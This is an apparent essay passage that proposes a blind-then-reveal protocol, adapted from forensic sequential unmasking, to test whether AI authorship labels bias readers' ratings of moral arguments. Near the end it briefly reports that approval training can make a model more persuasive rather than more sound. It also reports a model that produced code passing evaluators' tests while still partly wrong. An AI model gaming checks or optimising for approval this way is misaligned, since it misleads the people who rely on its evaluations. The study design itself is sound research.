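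An AI label is relevant to whether the survey exists, but it is crude evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, so the father can learn little about the survey from the label. It would help him more if somebody looked for the survey, which doesn't require revealing the author.

There is no point in hiding the source of a bare verdict, because blind raters could only report whether they already agreed with it. But showing the source may not protect the father either. Landes and colleagues and Krügel and colleagues found that people followed AI recommendations about as readily without reasons as with them. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), however, reports that unexplained AI recommendations influenced moral judgments less than explained ones, which had about as much influence as pressure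 from other people. Whichever result holds more widely, the father should ask for the reasons so that he can judge the argument itself.

### Judge first, then learn the source

Forensic scientists have a procedure for handling information that is relevant but can bias a judgment. In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed it for DNA evidence, which can be ambiguous when a sample is damaged or mixes several people's DNA. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may see a match in an unclear result.

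Under their procedure, the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample first and writes down which genetic markers would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and calculates how common a matching profile is in the population. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after recording all this. A case manager who knows the background decides what to test and keeps irrelevant details, such as a confession, from the analyst.

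The original procedure let analysts change their first interpretation as often as they liked if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that a record makes possible bias visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggested limiting the number of changes, or letting analysts add to their first interpretation but not delete from it. They also wanted analysts to state their confidence before seeing the suspect's profile. If an analyst later changed a confident judgment, another examiner could review it blind.

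The case for the procedure rests more on general psychology than on proof that it improves forensic work. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that fingerprint examiners in an early experiment changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. But Brent Ostrum, a critic of the proposal, pointed out that the two 2006 studies of qualified fingerprint examiners had only five and six participants. Another critic, the biologist Jeffrey Wells, said that nobody knew how common such bias was in DNA analysis, so laboratories that adopted the procedure wouldn't know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues agreed that more research was needed but thought it foolish to assume that DNA analysts were immune to bias.

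The same order suits a moral argument. A reader first rates the argument without knowing who wrote it, states her confidence and writes down the argument's worst fault. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a later version of the forensic method puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. The reader could therefore learn the result of a fact-check next, then any financial interests, and finally who the author is. Her first rating stays on the record, and she gives a reason for every revision.

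The reasons people give for changing a rating help distinguish evidence from prejudice. "I now doubt the survey, because chatbots sometimes invent sources" is a fair reason to lower a rating until someone has checked. "Machines shouldn't lecture people about right and wrong" is an opinion about who should give advice and identifies no fault in the argument. People can invent respectable reasons, so an organiser should test any large change to a confident rating, for example by asking a new reader who doesn't know the author to look for the alleged fault. If that reader finds it too, the revision was probably about the text.

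### A protocol for testing moral arguments

Wells's objection applies here too, so we need to test whether the procedure improves judgment. The design below would use 1,600 readers who have agreed in advance that some information may be missing or false.

1. **Write the arguments.** For each of 40 dilemmas, a person and an AI each write an argument of the same length. Editors match the style where they can do so without changing the reasons.
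2. **Plant the flaws.** Each argument has a sound version and one with a known fault, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow or a fact that contradicts the dilemma. The same kinds of fault go into the human and AI texts. This makes 160 texts.
3. **Assign the labels.** One group of 400 readers sees a human label on everything, another 400 see an AI label on everything, and 800 see no label. Half the labels are therefore false.
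4. **Collect the ratings.** Each reader rates texts on 20 different dilemmas, five of each combination of author and soundness, from 0 to 100. They rate agreement with the verdict separately. Four of the texts appear a second time, far from the first.
5. **Reveal the source.** The 800 readers without labels then go back over their ratings. Half of them learn the true authors and half learn nothing new. Both halves may revise, with reasons.

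This protocol combines the designs of two earlier experiments, which contain most of its parts. *Know Your Author* (2026) presented short fiction with a human label, an AI label or no label, but an AI had written all of it. The study of empathic advice used both human and AI authors but had no group without labels.

The most useful result is the gap between a reader's average rating of sound arguments and of flawed ones. Suppose a reader's ratings of similar texts have a standard deviation of 25 points, and readers' true gaps vary with a standard deviation of 10. With ten sound and ten flawed texts, the measured gap varies between readers with a standard deviation of √(625/10 + 625/10 + 100), or 15 points. The difference in average gap between two groups of 400 readers then has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the experiment would detect a true difference of 3 points about four times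 in five.

Comparing the AI with the human writers is harder. If the AI's lead has a standard deviation of 10 points across dilemmas, its average lead over 40 dilemmas has a standard error of at least 1.6 points, however many readers take part.

The repeated texts show how much readers change their ratings for no reason. The readers who revise without learning the source show how much ratings change after a second look alone, which may be enough to reveal a fault.

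### What would favour each side?

These invented averages show three possible outcomes for the AI's arguments.

| Stage | Sound arguments | Flawed arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating, source hidden | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Second look, nothing revealed | 70 | 47 | 23 |
| Second look, AI revealed: outcome A | 60 | 37 | 23 |
| Second look, AI revealed: outcome B | 69 | 39 | 30 |
| Second look, AI revealed: outcome C | 60 | 45 | 15 |

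Outcome A is a reason to hide the source, because the AI loses ten points whether its argument is good or bad, and readers get no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Outcome C is a stronger reason to hide it, because readers get worse at telling them apart. Outcome B is a reason to show the source, because readers find more of the flaws and hardly penalise the sound arguments.

The false labels would help explain outcome B. If an AI label also made readers better at finding flaws in human arguments, it would be acting as a general warning to read carefully, and organisers could give everyone that warning while still hiding the source. If the label helped only with the AI's own arguments, knowing the true source would itself be useful. Nahar's readers were no better at spotting fallacies with an AI label than without one, which is closer to outcome A than to B.

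A developer could also include arguments from the same model before and after approval training. If blind ratings rose for sound and flawed arguments alike, the training would have made the model more persuasive without making readers better at telling the two apart. That would be a reason to distrust high ratings for any model with similar training, whether or not readers saw a label.

The planted flaws would have to change from one test to the next. Wen and colleagues also trained a model to write computer programs. After training, it produced more programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but were still partly wrong. A model trained on a fixed set of moral tests could likewise avoid the faults those tests check for and keep the others.

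Planted flaws provide known errors of fact and logic to check readers' judgments against, but they don't establish which verdict is right. Suppose one argument concludes that the father should respect his daughter's privacy because trust matters most at her age, and another concludes that he should read the messages because her safety matters more. Both arguments are valid, their facts are true, and readers give each the same rating the second time, with or without a label. If 70 per cent of readers prefer the first argument, the protocol can show that the label didn't cause the preference, but not whether those readers are right.
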